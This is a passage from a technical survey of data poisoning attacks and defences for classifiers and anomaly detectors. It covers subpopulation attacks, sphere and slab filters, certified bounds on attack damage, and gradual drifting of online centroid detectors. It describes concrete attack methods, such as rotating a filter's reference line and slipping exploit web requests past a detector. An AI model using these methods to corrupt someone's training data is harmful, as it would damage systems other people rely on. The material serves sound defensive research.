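Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, measured this with EPIc, a defence that repeatedly removes training examples whose effect on the model is unlike that of the others. One task was to classify photographs of faces as blond or not blond, using a tenth of the CelebA collection. Images of blond men made up 0.9% of the training set, and images poisoned with a backdoor trigger made up another 1%. EPIc removed images of blond men at about the same rate as poisoned images, and removed images of the common groups much less often.

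To isolate the effect of these removals, the researchers also ran a version of EPIc that could not remove images from the rare group. Accuracy on the worst-classified group was 54.8% with this version and 40.5% with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was 93.9% and 94.0% respectively, so the usual practice of measuring only overall accuracy would have missed the loss. Both versions stopped the backdoor. In three further experiments with photographs of birds, the worst group lost between 3.2 and 6.7 percentage points, but these differences were comparable to the variation between the three runs of each experiment, so they are weaker evidence than the CelebA result.

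Protecting the rare images required group labels, which defenders often lack. A small trusted set may not help either. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues note that some defences use between 10 and 1,000 clean examples and usually assume that these follow the same distribution as the training data. If a group makes up 1% of the data, a random trusted set of 100 examples will contain none of its members about 37% of the time. A set of 1,000 will contain about ten, and the nearest-neighbour filter with k = 5 can recognise a new member only if at least five of them are close to it. The researchers suggest a trusted set with balanced groups, but acknowledge that collecting enough labelled examples from rare groups may be difficult.

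Training methods meant to help rare groups can make poisoning worse. One such method, Just Train Twice, trains a rough model, then does a second training run in which the examples that model got wrong are repeated many times. On the full CelebA collection, it selected 96.7% of the blond men for repetition, but also 99.9% of the poison. The backdoor then worked in 97.7% of cases, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poison from being repeated. Combining such methods with EPIc did not solve the problem, because settings strict enough to stop the attack removed too many rare images, and looser settings left poison for the second training run to amplify.

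Filtering before fairness training has also given mixed results on tabular data. *FR-Train* (2020) used criminal-justice and census records in which an attacker had flipped the labels of 10% of the training data, all in one group. Cleaning the data before applying one of three fairness methods did not always improve accuracy and fairness, and sometimes lowered them.

Filtering can also lower accuracy for reasons other than the loss of clean data. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on clean inputs fell from 88.3% to 74.2% after TraceGuard removed the poisoned examples and about 4% of the clean ones. When the researchers used their knowledge of which examples were poisoned to remove the same number, accuracy was even lower, at 71.2%. The poisoned examples had apparently also taught the model something useful.

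### Poisoning a single subpopulation

An attacker can exploit the weak position of small groups with a subpopulation attack, in which he tries to raise the model's error on one kind of input without changing its behaviour on others. *Fragile Giants* (2024) places this between indiscriminate and targeted attacks, because the attacker targets a whole distribution of inputs and does not need to know the exact ones in advance.

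Jagielski and colleagues, who introduced the attack, assume an attacker who cannot see the victim's training data but has similar data of his own. He chooses a group either by known attributes, such as age and race, or by clustering his data in the internal representation of a network he has trained. He then takes examples of that group from his data, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the victim's training set. On CIFAR-10, 126 such images, about 0.5% of the 25,000 training images, produced an error of 74% on one subpopulation. In census data, poisoning aimed at Black women who had finished high school reduced the accuracy of income predictions for them from 91.4% to 76.7%.

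As in any label flipping, the inputs are genuine, and in a small group the wrong labels can be as common as the right ones. Jagielski and colleagues use this to prove an impossibility result, based on Feldman's (2020) model of long-tailed data, in which the data consist of many separate groups, some of them rare. Suppose n training points fall into k groups, and the learner chooses one label for each group. The smallest group has at most n/k points. If the attacker adds the same number of points with the opposite label, the data support both labels equally well, and the learner has less than an even chance of returning the same model as without the attack. With 100,000 points in 1,000 groups, this takes at most 100 poisoned points, as many as the filter in the earlier example left behind.

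Real learners do not always decide group by group, and no subpopulation in the experiments fell to zero accuracy. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that vulnerability still varied widely between groups in census data under stronger attacks. The theorem also covers only defences without human input. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a diverse, carefully annotated validation set could reveal such an attack if the defender knows which groups to check.

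The automatic filters tested did poorly. Activation clustering, which looks for suspicious clusters in a network's internal representation, found all the poison in a set of face photographs. But it removed 25.7% of the training set, or about 1,800 images, of which probably only a few dozen were poisoned. The attack had raised the target group's error by 22.2 percentage points, and after filtering the increase was still 18.8 points. On film reviews, a second filter, spectral signatures, removed 15% of the data but only 13.3% of the poison. Removing the same number of reviews at random would, on average, have caught slightly more of the poison.

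### Provoking the removal of clean points

A filter that learns from the poisoned data can also remove genuine points instead of the poison. Jagielski and colleagues show this with TRIM on an artificial data set of three groups with 20 points each. The attacker adds 30 points with the wrong label to one group. These outnumber the group's genuine points, so the first model learns the wrong label and the genuine points have high losses. TRIM removes them as suspected poison, and the next model is even more wrong about the group than a model trained without a defence.

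TRIM's results on real face photographs were inconsistent. With two poisoned points for every genuine member of the target subpopulation, TRIM reduced the damage to one subpopulation from 48 percentage points to zero, but the damage to another rose slightly, from 24 points to 26.

An attacker could also cause such removals deliberately. TraceGuard's refinement step looks for phrases that are common among the suspicious examples but uncommon in the whole collection, and it can then remove every example that contains one. An attacker could put a rare but legitimate phrase, such as the name of a small company, into examples designed to look suspicious. If the filter selected that phrase, it would also delete the genuine examples about the company. Li and colleagues tested adaptive attackers that tried to get poison past the filter, but none that tried to provoke such removals.

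The percentile rule with a clean trusted set is much harder for an attacker to manipulate, because new points cannot change the threshold or one another's scores. An attacker can still exploit the filter's errors. If the filter already rejects most genuine members of a rare group, the attacker needs fewer mislabelled examples to outnumber the genuine ones it keeps, as long as the mislabelled examples pass the filter under their false label.

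## Distance from the class centre, and a bound on the worst attack

Testing a filter against known attacks cannot rule out an unknown attack that gets past it. A claim about every possible attack needs a mathematical argument, which is easiest to make for a filter with a simple shape. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore studied two filters that measure distance from the class centroids. They calculated an approximate upper limit on the damage any indiscriminate attack could do to a linear classifier protected by both.

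### The sphere and the slab

Suppose the data have two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Write μ_y for the centroid of the class that a point's label names and μ_−y for the centroid of the other class. The sphere filter keeps a point x with label y if

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line length and r_y is the threshold for the class. The feasible set for each class is a ball around its centroid.

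The slab filter looks only at the direction that separates the two centroids. It keeps the point if

|(x − μ_y) · (μ_y − μ_−y)| ≤ s_y.

The score on the left is the distance from the point to its centroid, measured along the line through the two class centroids, multiplied by the distance between them. The feasible set for each class lies between two parallel planes, one on either side of the class centroid, and is unbounded in directions parallel to the planes.

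Each filter misses points that the other catches. If the centroids are at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), a first-class point at (2, 10) has a slab score of (0, 10) · (4, 0) = 0, so the slab filter keeps it even though it is 10 units from its centroid. A sphere filter with a radius of 5 removes it. A point at the second centroid, (−2, 0), that is labelled as first class is 4 units from the first centroid, so the sphere filter keeps it. Its slab score is 16, so a slab filter with a threshold of 12, which allows 3 units along the line between the centroids, removes it.

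The defender could also catch that point by shrinking the sphere. But in data with many coordinates, genuine points differ a little from their centroid in each coordinate. These differences add up, so the radius has to be large enough to keep the genuine points.

Koh and colleagues later measured what each filter adds. They call the distance limit essential, because without it an attacker can change the model arbitrarily. The slab made a smaller difference. With both filters, one of their attacks barely affected a classifier for handwritten 1s and 7s at 1% poison, and raised the error on photographs of dogs and fish from 1% to 5%. Without the slab, the errors reached 4% and 8%.

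### From the test loss to one worst point

The certificate, as Steinhardt and colleagues call their bound, uses the game described earlier, with n clean points C and εn poisoned points P. Write F for the feasible set, which for now the poison cannot influence, and ℓ(θ; x, y) for the loss of the model θ on one point. L(θ; S) is here the sum of the losses on all points in S. The experiments use a support vector machine with the hinge loss,

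ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y θ·x).

This loss is zero for a point that lies far enough on the correct side of the dividing line, and it grows steadily as the point moves further onto the wrong side.

The defender wants to know the highest test loss that any P can cause. Finding it exactly means solving the nested problem from before. Three steps replace it with an easier one:

1. Replace the test loss with the average loss on the clean training points, L(θ; C)/n. The two are close if the model has not overfitted, meaning that it has not learned accidental details of its training data.
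2. Add the loss on the poison that passes the filter. A loss is never negative, so the total L(θ; C ∪ P)/n cannot be smaller than the clean part alone.
3. Assume that the defender trains on all the clean points, including those the filter would remove.

The attacker now maximises the same quantity that the defender minimises. Only poison inside F reaches the model, so the worst case is the minimax loss

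M = max over P ⊆ F of min over θ of L(θ; C ∪ P)/n.

This still requires a search over all sets of εn points. The next step is to reverse the order of play, so that the defender commits to a model first and the attacker then chooses the poison. Seeing the model first cannot hurt the attacker, so the resulting value is at least M.

Reversing the order also makes the attacker's choice simple. Once θ is fixed, each poisoned point adds its own loss to the total and has no effect on the others. The attacker does best by finding the single point in F with the highest loss and using εn copies of it. The average loss is then

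U(θ) = L(θ; C)/n + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y),

which is the clean loss plus ε times the worst loss inside the feasible set. M is at most U(θ) for every θ, so any model gives a valid bound, and the model with the lowest U gives the tightest one.

The example with two centroids shows how the filters enter the bound. Take the model θ = (1, 0.2), which relies mainly on the horizontal coordinate, and suppose its average loss on clean data is 0.02. The sphere has a radius of 5 and the slab allows 3 units along the line. The worst feasible point with the first label is then (−1, −4), which lies 3 units towards the other class and 4 units down. There θ·x = −1.8, so the loss is 2.8. With 3% poison,

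U(θ) = 0.02 + 0.03 × 2.8 = 0.104.

With the sphere alone, the worst loss would be about 4.1 and U about 0.143. With the slab alone, U would be infinite for this model, because the attacker could move the point down without limit.

A bound on the average hinge loss also bounds the error rate, because every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1. If the three steps hold, no attack in the example can push the error above 10.4%.

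### Computing the bound and an attack together

The hinge loss is convex in θ, which means that its graph never curves downwards, and U is then convex too. A convex function has no misleading local dips, so a procedure that keeps moving downhill will approach the lowest value. Steinhardt and colleagues do this with a method from online learning, in which a model meets examples one at a time and adjusts after each:

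1. Start with θ = 0.
2. Find the point in F on which the current model has the highest loss, and add it to the attack.
3. Calculate U(θ) from that point, and record it if it is the lowest value yet.
4. Move θ by a small step that reduces the clean loss plus ε times the loss on the new point.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has εn points.

Step 2 is manageable because the point with the highest hinge loss is the one with the lowest value of y θ·x. For a given label, this value is a linear function of x, and the sphere and slab enclose a convex region, so standard software can find the minimum. The algorithm does this for each label and keeps the point with the higher loss. For 30% poison on the 13,007 images of 1s and 7s, it runs for about 3,900 rounds.

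The output is a bound U*, the lowest U recorded, and an attack P. If the defender trains on C and P together and obtains the model θ̃, then

L(θ̃; C ∪ P)/n ≤ M ≤ U*.

The left side is the loss from one attack, so it cannot exceed the maximum over all attacks. If the two ends are close, the attack is nearly the worst possible by this measure, and the bound overestimates M by little, if at all.

The gap between the two ends can be bounded using regret, which is the total loss of the changing model over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. In each round, the changing model is evaluated on the worst point for its current parameters, so its loss is U(θ), which is never below U*. The best single model is evaluated on all the chosen points, and its average loss is that of the model trained on C ∪ P. The gap is therefore at most the average regret per round.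 With a suitable step size, the average regret shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so the gap shrinks towards zero as the data set grows.

### Results when the filter knows the true centroids

Steinhardt and colleagues first studied what they call an oracle defence, in which the filter uses the true centroids, as if the defender knew exactly what distribution the clean data came from. They set the thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data and let the attacker add up to 30% poison, far more than most attackers could supply.

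The experiments used two image tasks, telling 1s from 7s in MNIST and telling dogs from fish in Dogfish. Dogfish has 1,800 training photographs, each described by 2,048 numbers taken from a neural network's internal representation. Without poisoned data, the classifier's error was about 1% on both tasks.

No attack in the paper pushed the error above 4% on either task, even at 30% poison. The certified upper bounds were 7% for MNIST and 10% for Dogfish. Part of the gap between the bounds and the measured errors may come from the hinge loss, which also counts points that the model classifies correctly but by too small a margin.

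The algorithm's own attack was consistently the strongest. Flipping the labels of genuine points did too little damage, and a gradient attack of the kind described earlier seemed to get stuck at mediocre solutions. The algorithm's attack placed most of its poison around a single point on the boundary of the feasible set. The formula for U would suggest this, because one location with the highest loss is enough to reach the maximum.

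The results for text were much worse. Steinhardt and colleagues used 4,137 emails from the Enron spam collection and 25,000 IMDB film reviews, which a classifier sorts into favourable and unfavourable. Each coordinate is the count of one word, with about 5,000 coordinates for Enron and 89,527 for IMDB. Adding 750 fake reviews (3% poison) raised the error on IMDB from 12% to 23%, even though every fake review had to pass a filter that used the true centroids. Koh and colleagues later reached 29% with a stronger attack.

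The bound is also less informative for text. A word cannot appear 1.3 times in a review, so the attacker has to find the worst point among whole-number counts, which is much harder to compute. Allowing fractions still gives a valid upper bound, because it only adds to the attacker's options, but the points that reach this bound do not correspond to any text. For IMDB, Steinhardt and colleagues turned them into possible word counts by random rounding, so that 1.3 became 2 30% of the time and 1 otherwise. This left a large gap between the bound and the attack on both text collections. The worst possible damage could therefore be well above what the attack achieved.

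### Why some data are easier to poison

The images of 1s and 7s form two well-separated groups, and the slab keeps the points with each label close to their own group. This leaves an attacker little room to place a point that passes the filter but contradicts the rest of the data. In the IMDB data, the centroids are close together compared with the spread of the reviews. Most of the 89,527 words are weak indicators of whether a review is favourable, so they add to the spread of genuine reviews without separating the two classes, and the defender has to accept a large feasible set. Steinhardt and colleagues give this as the likely reason for the difference.

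Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) quantified the explanation in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* They trained a classifier on clean data and projected all points onto the direction of its weights, the only direction that affects its decisions. They then measured the distance between the class averages, the spread within each class and the length of the feasible set along that direction. They also proved a bound with the same two parts as U(θ), evaluated at the clean classifier. The clean loss tends to be lower when the classes are compact and far apart, and the poison's part grows with the length of the feasible set.

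The table gives their results for a linear support vector machine with no filter, where only natural limits, such as the range of pixel values, restrict the poison. The increase in error is the largest that any of the leading attacks achieved with 3% poison. Adult is a collection of census records, and "filtered Enron" leaves out the 3% of emails nearest the dividing line.

| Data set | Error without poison | Increase in error (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ length of feasible set |
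|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Low error on clean data does not show that a classifier is safe from poisoning. The classifier makes almost no mistakes on filtered Enron, yet 3% poison adds 33 percentage points to its error. On Adult, it misclassifies more than a fifth of the records, and poison adds little to that. The two ratios predict the damage much better, although for Adult only when they are calculated from records that the clean classifier gets right, as in the table.

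Suya and colleagues then applied the sphere and slab filters to Enron. This raised the ratio of separation to the length of the feasible set from 0.01 to 0.11, but the ratio of separation to spread stayed at 1.18. With the filters, poisoning raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, an increase of 25.6 points, compared with 31.9 points without them. Judging by the last column of the table, filtered Enron should be safer than unfiltered Dogfish, but Enron's error rose more than three times as much, apparently because a smaller feasible set cannot make up for overlapping classes.

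If so, a defender may gain more from better coordinates than from a stricter threshold. In a preliminary experiment, the same researchers trained linear classifiers to separate photographs of trucks and ships, using coordinates from neural networks trained on clean data. Deeper networks and longer training increased the separation between the classes and reduced the damage from poison. The correlation between each of the two ratios and the increase in error was −0.98. The researchers note that these are only correlations, which do not establish that the ratios cause the difference.

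### What the bound takes for granted

The certificate depends on two approximations, made in steps 1 and 3 of the derivation. The first is that the training loss is close to the test loss. Steinhardt and colleagues support it with a known theorem about models whose weights have a length of at most ρ, on inputs whose length is at most R. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the clean training loss of every such model differs from its test loss by no more than

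ρR (√(4/n) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)).

At 95% confidence, this is 0.028ρR for the MNIST task and 0.076ρR for Dogfish. The product ρR must be at least 1, because otherwise the classifier could not reduce the hinge loss to zero on any point. The theorem's limit on the difference is therefore at least 7.6 percentage points for Dogfish, almost as much as the certified 10%. The real difference may be far smaller, but the theorem alone does not guarantee that. Koh and colleagues point out that Dogfish has about as many coordinates as training points, which may let an attacker exploit overfitting.

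The other approximation is that removing clean outliers hardly changes the model. This seems reasonable for the overall error, since the filters used by Suya and colleagues raised the error on clean Enron data only from 2.9% to 3.2%. It is less safe for the rare groups discussed earlier, and the certificate would not show harm to them because it bounds only an average. For the same reason, it gives no guarantee against a targeted attack on a few inputs.

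The bound also requires a convex loss. The definition of M assumes that training finds the model with the lowest loss on the data it receives, which ordinary training can do when the loss is convex. A neural network's loss has many local minima, and an attacker could place the poison so that training ends in one with a loss above M. The algorithm might still produce useful attacks on such a model, but U* would no longer limit the damage. The bound still applies to Dogfish because only the linear classifier on top of the network's representation is trained on the poisoned data.

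Later certificates for neural networks use a different method. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) calculates a range for each parameter that contains every value training could reach under a given set of attacks. From these ranges it derives the highest and lowest scores the model could give each class on a test input. If one class's highest possible score is below another's lowest, no attack in the set can make the model predict the first class. The method follows the training steps, so it does not need to assume that training finds the best model.

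### Data that arrive one at a time

The certificate covers a defender who trains on the whole data set at once. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) studies the same two filters, with centroids computed from a trusted set, for a classifier that updates after every new example. The attacker can do more harm in this setting because he can put his poison at the end of the stream, where no clean examples follow to undo its effect.

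They used logistic regression, in which an example x with label y moves the weights in the direction of yx. If the feasible set for either class surrounds the origin, the attacker can find a short vector that passes the filter in any direction. He can then steer the weights to any target, and the number of points he needs grows only with the logarithm of the precision he wants. For the sphere filter, this happens whenever the threshold exceeds the distance from either centroid to the origin. The centroids in the example above are 2 units from the origin, so both the sphere of radius 5 and the slab of 3 units leave the model open to this attack. The same filters kept U at 0.104 when the defender trained on all the data together.

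A strict enough threshold can make an attack impossible. If every point that passes the filter would push the weights away from the attacker's target, adding more points will not help the attacker reach it. In the experiments, the slab filter was the strongest of those tested, and it blocked attacks even at thresholds that kept 70–80% of the clean examples.

Wang and colleagues also measured errors over a whole stream in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. The attack again did the most damage on IMDB, even though they had reduced each review to 100 coordinates. Filtering by distance to the centroid protected IMDB no better than simply limiting the length of the input vector. For most combinations of filter and data, the error was lowest when the threshold kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples. A stricter threshold slowed learning, and a looser one let the attacker move the model faster.

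*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) extends certificates to an adversary who watches online training and chooses each poisoned point in response to everything the model has done so far. The certificates bound the damage such an adversary can do.

### What a designer can use the certificate for

Steinhardt and colleagues intend their certificate for the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed model. The calculation needs the clean data, which a defender under attack cannot tell apart from the poison. A designer can instead run it on several known clean data sets that resemble the intended application, to see how much damage a proposed filter would allow. The method works for any fixed filter, not only a sphere or a slab, as long as the designer can efficiently find the point in the feasible set with the highest loss.

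The oracle filter is a best case, because no real defender knows the true centroids. If an attack gets past it, as on IMDB, a similar filter that has to estimate its centroids is unlikely to do better. Good results with the oracle filter are weaker evidence that a real filter will work. When Steinhardt and colleagues computed the centroids from the poisoned data, an attack with 30% poison raised the error on the MNIST task to 40%, far above the 7% they had certified for the true centroids.

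## Poison that moves the filter's own reference point

The filter that failed at 30% poison uses the same formulas as the oracle filter and differs only in where its centroids come from. When a defender computes the centroids from the data being filtered, every poisoned point affects the centroids used to judge it.

Other filters have the same weakness. In a k-NN filter, poisoned points can serve as near neighbours for one another. Poison can also move the threshold if the filter removes a fixed share of the data. Suppose it removes the highest-scoring 5% of a class with 1,000 genuine points, which is 50 points when there is no attack. If an attacker adds 40 decoys with very high scores, the filter removes 52 points, of which only 12 are genuine. The threshold has therefore risen from the 95th to nearly the 99th percentile of the genuine scores, and harmful points that the old threshold would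 have excluded can pass.

*Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, an article by the security company F-Secure, describes this trick against a detector that many computers train together. The detector looks for rare cases of one program launching another. An attacker who controls one of the computers reports many rare launches unrelated to his plan. This lowers all of the detector's thresholds, so the launch he intends looks less unusual.

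### Turning the slab

The strongest attack on a fixed filter can put all its poison at one location, but an attacker facing a data-dependent filter has to choose the poisoned points together, because each one affects whether the others pass. Steinhardt and colleagues showed that for a linear support vector machine with two classes, the best attack needs at most four distinct points, two in each class. They searched for the best positions and tried many random ways of dividing the poison among them. With 30% poison, their attack caused 40% error on the MNIST task and raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 22%.

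The attack worked mainly by rotating the slab, whose direction depends on the line between the two centroids. In the earlier example, the centroids are at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the sphere has a radius of 5, and the slab allows 3 units along the line. Suppose each class has 100 genuine points, and the attacker wants to place points with the first label at (−5, 3), beyond the other class's centroid. The clean filter would remove them because they exceed both limits, lying 7.6 units from their own centroid and 7 units from it along the line.

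But 60 such points, a poison fraction of 30%, move the first centroid to about (−0.6, 1.1), which turns the line between the centroids by 39 degrees. The poisoned points are now 4.8 units from their own centroid and 2.2 units from it along the new line, so they pass both filters. They pass the slab filter only because the line turned. If the attacker put the 60 points at (−5, 0) instead, the centroid would move but the line would keep its direction. The points would then be 4.4 units from their centroid along the line, and the slab filter would remove them.

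The attack on the MNIST task had the same geometry. It put almost all of its poison in one place, far beyond the centroid of the other class, and the sphere alone could not filter it out.

Turning the slab takes a lot of poison. Suppose a class has n genuine points, and the attacker adds m points that must end up within a distance r of the poisoned centroid. If the centroid moves by s, the poison can lie at most s + r from the original centroid. The new centroid is the average of all n + m points, so s can be at most m(s + r)/(n + m), which simplifies to

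s ≤ r × m/n.

In the example, 60 points can therefore move the centroid by at most 3 units, and the attack moved it by 2.9. With 3% poison, the attacker has only six points, which can move the centroid by at most 0.3 units. This agrees with Steinhardt and colleagues' results at low levels of poison. With 5% or less, the MNIST task remained safe, with a training loss of at most 0.12, and they describe Dogfish as resilient at that level too.

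The limit assumes that every poisoned point survives the filter. In Koh and colleagues' procedure, the defender computes the centroid before removing any points, so a very distant point shifts the centroid even if the filter then discards it. This weakens their argument that a single distant point cannot change the centroid arbitrarily because the sphere filter would remove it. In a class of 100 points, one extra point 1,000 units away moves the average by almost 10 units. The defender would have to recompute the centroid after each round of removals to undo the shift. Limits on feature values, such as pixel ranges, prevent such extreme points in some data, but Koh and colleagues place no limits on the coordinates in Dogfish.

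They also measured how much an attacker gains by accounting for the way poison shifts the filter. Their attack finds the most harmful positions for the poison under the current filter, recomputes the filter with that poison included, and repeats. With 30% poison on the MNIST task, this attack raised the error by 7.5 percentage points. An attack designed only for the filter computed from clean data raised the error by 1.1 points. In both cases, the defender computed the filter from the poisoned data.

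Even the better of these results is far below the 39 points that Steinhardt and colleagues' attack achieved. Koh and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen poor step sizes or starting points, or that their method may work poorly with large amounts of poison. A defender who tested a filter only against their attack would have badly underestimated the danger. At 3% poison, accounting for the filter's movement mattered much less. It added a few percentage points to the error on Enron, and Koh and colleagues left it out of their later attacks.

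### Dragging the centre one point at a time

Few attackers can supply 30% of a training set at once, but they can gradually shift a filter that keeps learning. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector that accepts any point within a radius r of its centre and then updates the centre with that point. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular point outside this ball, such as a malicious request to a web server. He first sends a harmless point on the edge of the ball, in the direction of his target. The detector accepts it and the centre moves slightly towards the target, so the next point can be a little closer to the target.

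The cost of this attack follows from the formula for an average. If the centre c is the average of n points, a new point x moves it to

c + (x − c)/(n + 1).

A point on the edge is r away from c, so it moves the centre by r/(n + 1). The next one moves it by r/(n + 2), because the average now includes one more point. After i poisoned points, the total shift is

r × (1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)) ≈ r × ln(1 + i/n).

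The attacker therefore needs about n(e^D − 1) points to move the centre by D radii, which is 1.7n points for one radius and 147n for five. Kloft and Laskov prove that no other sequence of accepted points moves the centre faster. Nelson and Joseph had already shown in 2006 that the number of points needed grows exponentially with the distance.

This protection depends on the detector keeping all its past data. Old data then increasingly outweigh new data, so the detector becomes slow to follow genuine changes in traffic. The usual remedy is to keep the number of points fixed at n, so that each new point replaces an old one. In the simplest version, the detector subtracts one average point for each point it adds. Every point on the edge then moves the centre by r/n, however many came before it, so a shift of D radii takes only Dn points.

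| Shift needed, in radii | Poisoned points if all data are kept | Poisoned points with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.20n | 0.18n |
| 1 | 1.7n | n |
| 2 | 6.4n | 2n |
| 5 | 147n | 5n |

Discarding the oldest point or a random one is no safer. Kloft and Laskov also tested a rule in which each new point replaces the one most similar to it. In simulations with 100 starting points, the shift still grew in proportion to the number of poisoned points, and it grew faster in data with more coordinates. This rule had seemed more promising because a poisoned point would tend to replace another poisoned point nearby, which should preserve the variety of the data.

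They explain this with a rough geometric argument. A poisoned point can lie about r × n^(−1/d) from the point it replaces, where n is the number of points and d is the number of coordinates. With 100 points, this distance is 0.1r in two dimensions but 0.95r in 100 dimensions. In high dimensions, even the nearest old point is far away, so replacing it moves the centre nearly as much as under the simpler rules.

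The first row of the table matters most for real attacks. Kloft and Laskov used 2,950 harmless web requests and malicious requests from 20 kinds of exploit, and set the radius so that the detector rejected 0.1% of harmless requests. The exploits typically lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the ball. Over such short distances, the exponential growth in the number of poisoned points needed has little effect, so a detector that keeps all its data is almost as easy to move as one that discards old data.

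In a test with 250 starting requests and the most-similar rule, the attacker never had to replace more than 35% of them, which is fewer than 90 requests. The attacker must also turn the ideal positions into working requests, which Kloft and Laskov did by joining genuine requests together. They proposed hiding the result in a part of the message that web servers should ignore. The requests became very long, which could reveal the attack.

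### When genuine traffic pulls the centre back

These costs assume that the attacker sends all the new data. If genuine points keep arriving, they pull the centre back towards its original position. Suppose a share ν of the new points is poison and the centre has already moved by D radii. With a fixed window, each poisoned point moves it outwards by r/n, and each genuine point moves it back by Dr/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the centre stops at

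D = ν/(1 − ν).

This ratio is the poison fraction ε, the number of poisoned points per genuine one. An attacker with ε = 0.03 can therefore move the centre by only 0.03 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. To move it a full radius, the attacker would have to send half of all traffic.

Kloft and Laskov used the formula to calculate that each of the 20 exploits would require the attacker to send between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. They simulated one exploit for which the formula gave 15.2%. The attack failed when the attacker sent 14% of the traffic and succeeded when he sent 16%. Such shares would be hard to reach on a busy website but may be easy to reach on a small one. An attacker could also raise his share by sending his requests when there is little genuine traffic.

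The calculation takes for granted that the detector accepts every genuine point. As the ball moves, some genuine points fall outside it, and the detector stops learning from them. They no longer pull the centre back, so the attack can speed up. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose to watch the rate at which the detector rejects genuine points. If this rate exceeds a limit α, the defender switches off learning and restores an earlier, safe version of the centre. The average shift is then at most

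(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With 5% poison and a 0.5% limit on the share of genuine points rejected, the bound is 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 if the detector accepted all genuine points. But the defender has to know which points are genuine to measure that share, so this protection also needs a small trusted set. In the experiments, the researchers used 500 held-out harmless requests.

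### A starting set that the attacker cannot change

A defender can also build the whole filter from trusted data and never update it. Wang and colleagues did this in their study of online learning, described earlier. Their attacker knows the centroids and the threshold but cannot change them, so he cannot rotate the slab either.

The drawback is that the filter cannot adapt to genuine changes in the data unless someone checks new points and adds them. Updating the filter automatically with the points it accepts would avoid that work but make the gradual attack possible again.

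A fixed filter also doesn't stop the poison it accepts from moving the model. Wang and colleagues show with two artificial cases that the harm depends on how fast the model learns from clean data. In both, the filter limits only the length of each input, and the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones.

In the first example, every input is either 1 or −1, and the label is the input's sign. A single clean example contains everything the model has to learn, so clean data quickly corrects the effect of any poison. The attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples.

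The second example has 10,000 coordinates. Each clean input is 1 or −1 in one coordinate and zero in all the others, and the label is again the sign. A clean example therefore gives the model information about only one coordinate, while a poisoned one can affect all 10,000. The attacker has a more than 99% chance of making the model misclassify at least half of the first million clean examples. The filter and the share of poison are the same as in the first example, so testing a fixed filter on an easy task may reveal little about how well the filter works on a hard one.

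### Voting among time slices

A defender may have no trusted data, for instance when only a recording of past traffic is available. The voting method of Cretu and colleagues does not need trusted data because it trains a separate small model on each time slice. An attacker gains little by sending poison when genuine traffic is low, because this spoils only a few of the models.

The method is known to be vulnerable to long-lasting attacks. If each small model were a centroid with a fixed radius, an attacker who sent 10% of the traffic in every slice could move all the centroids by up to 0.11 radii in the same direction, as far as he could move a single centroid computed from the whole recording. The vote would not reveal the shift because all the models would be wrong in the same way. Kloft and Laskov describe a gradual attack of this kind, which works through small steps over a long time.

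Cretu's group also proposed combining models from different sites. An attacker who had poisoned one site for weeks would then have to get past models from sites he had never touched. The sites must have similar traffic, because otherwise models from other sites would vote to remove much of a site's normal traffic along with the poison.

### Centres that resist extreme points

A defender can also replace the average with a statistic that is harder to move, such as the median. Suppose the genuine values in one coordinate are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If an attacker adds 30% as many poison points as there are genuine ones, all on one side, the median moves from the 50th to the 65th percentile of the genuine values, a shift of 0.39σ. Placing the poison further out does not increase the shift. With 3%, the shift is only 0.04σ. The attacker can move the median as far as he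 likes only if he adds at least as many points as there are genuine ones.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, used robust statistics of this kind to protect a detector of unusual network traffic. The detector relies on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. It treats variation in those directions as normal and raises an alarm at large deviations in any other direction. An attacker can therefore add variation to the training data in the direction a later attack will use, so that the detector learns to treat that direction as normal. The defence replaces ordinary PCA with a version less affected by extreme points.

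A median taken separately in each coordinate is much less robust when there are many coordinates. In a class with 784 independent, normally distributed coordinates (one per pixel of an MNIST image), each with standard deviation σ, genuine points lie about 28σ from the centre. An attacker who supplies 30% of the class's points can place them all at 0.39σ from the centre in every coordinate. This moves the median by 0.39σ in each coordinate, or about 11σ in total.

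The poison is only 11σ from the true centre, much closer than the genuine points are, so a sphere filter would keep it. It would move an ordinary average by only 2.5σ. The median protects against points that are extremely far away, but an attacker who places poison near the centre can move the median further than they could move the average.

More sophisticated methods for estimating a centre handle many coordinates better and have proven guarantees. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that these guarantees hold only for particular algorithms and depend on assumptions about the distribution of the clean data. The guarantees also mostly describe how the error changes as the amount of data grows, and rarely give a useful numerical limit for a specific data set.

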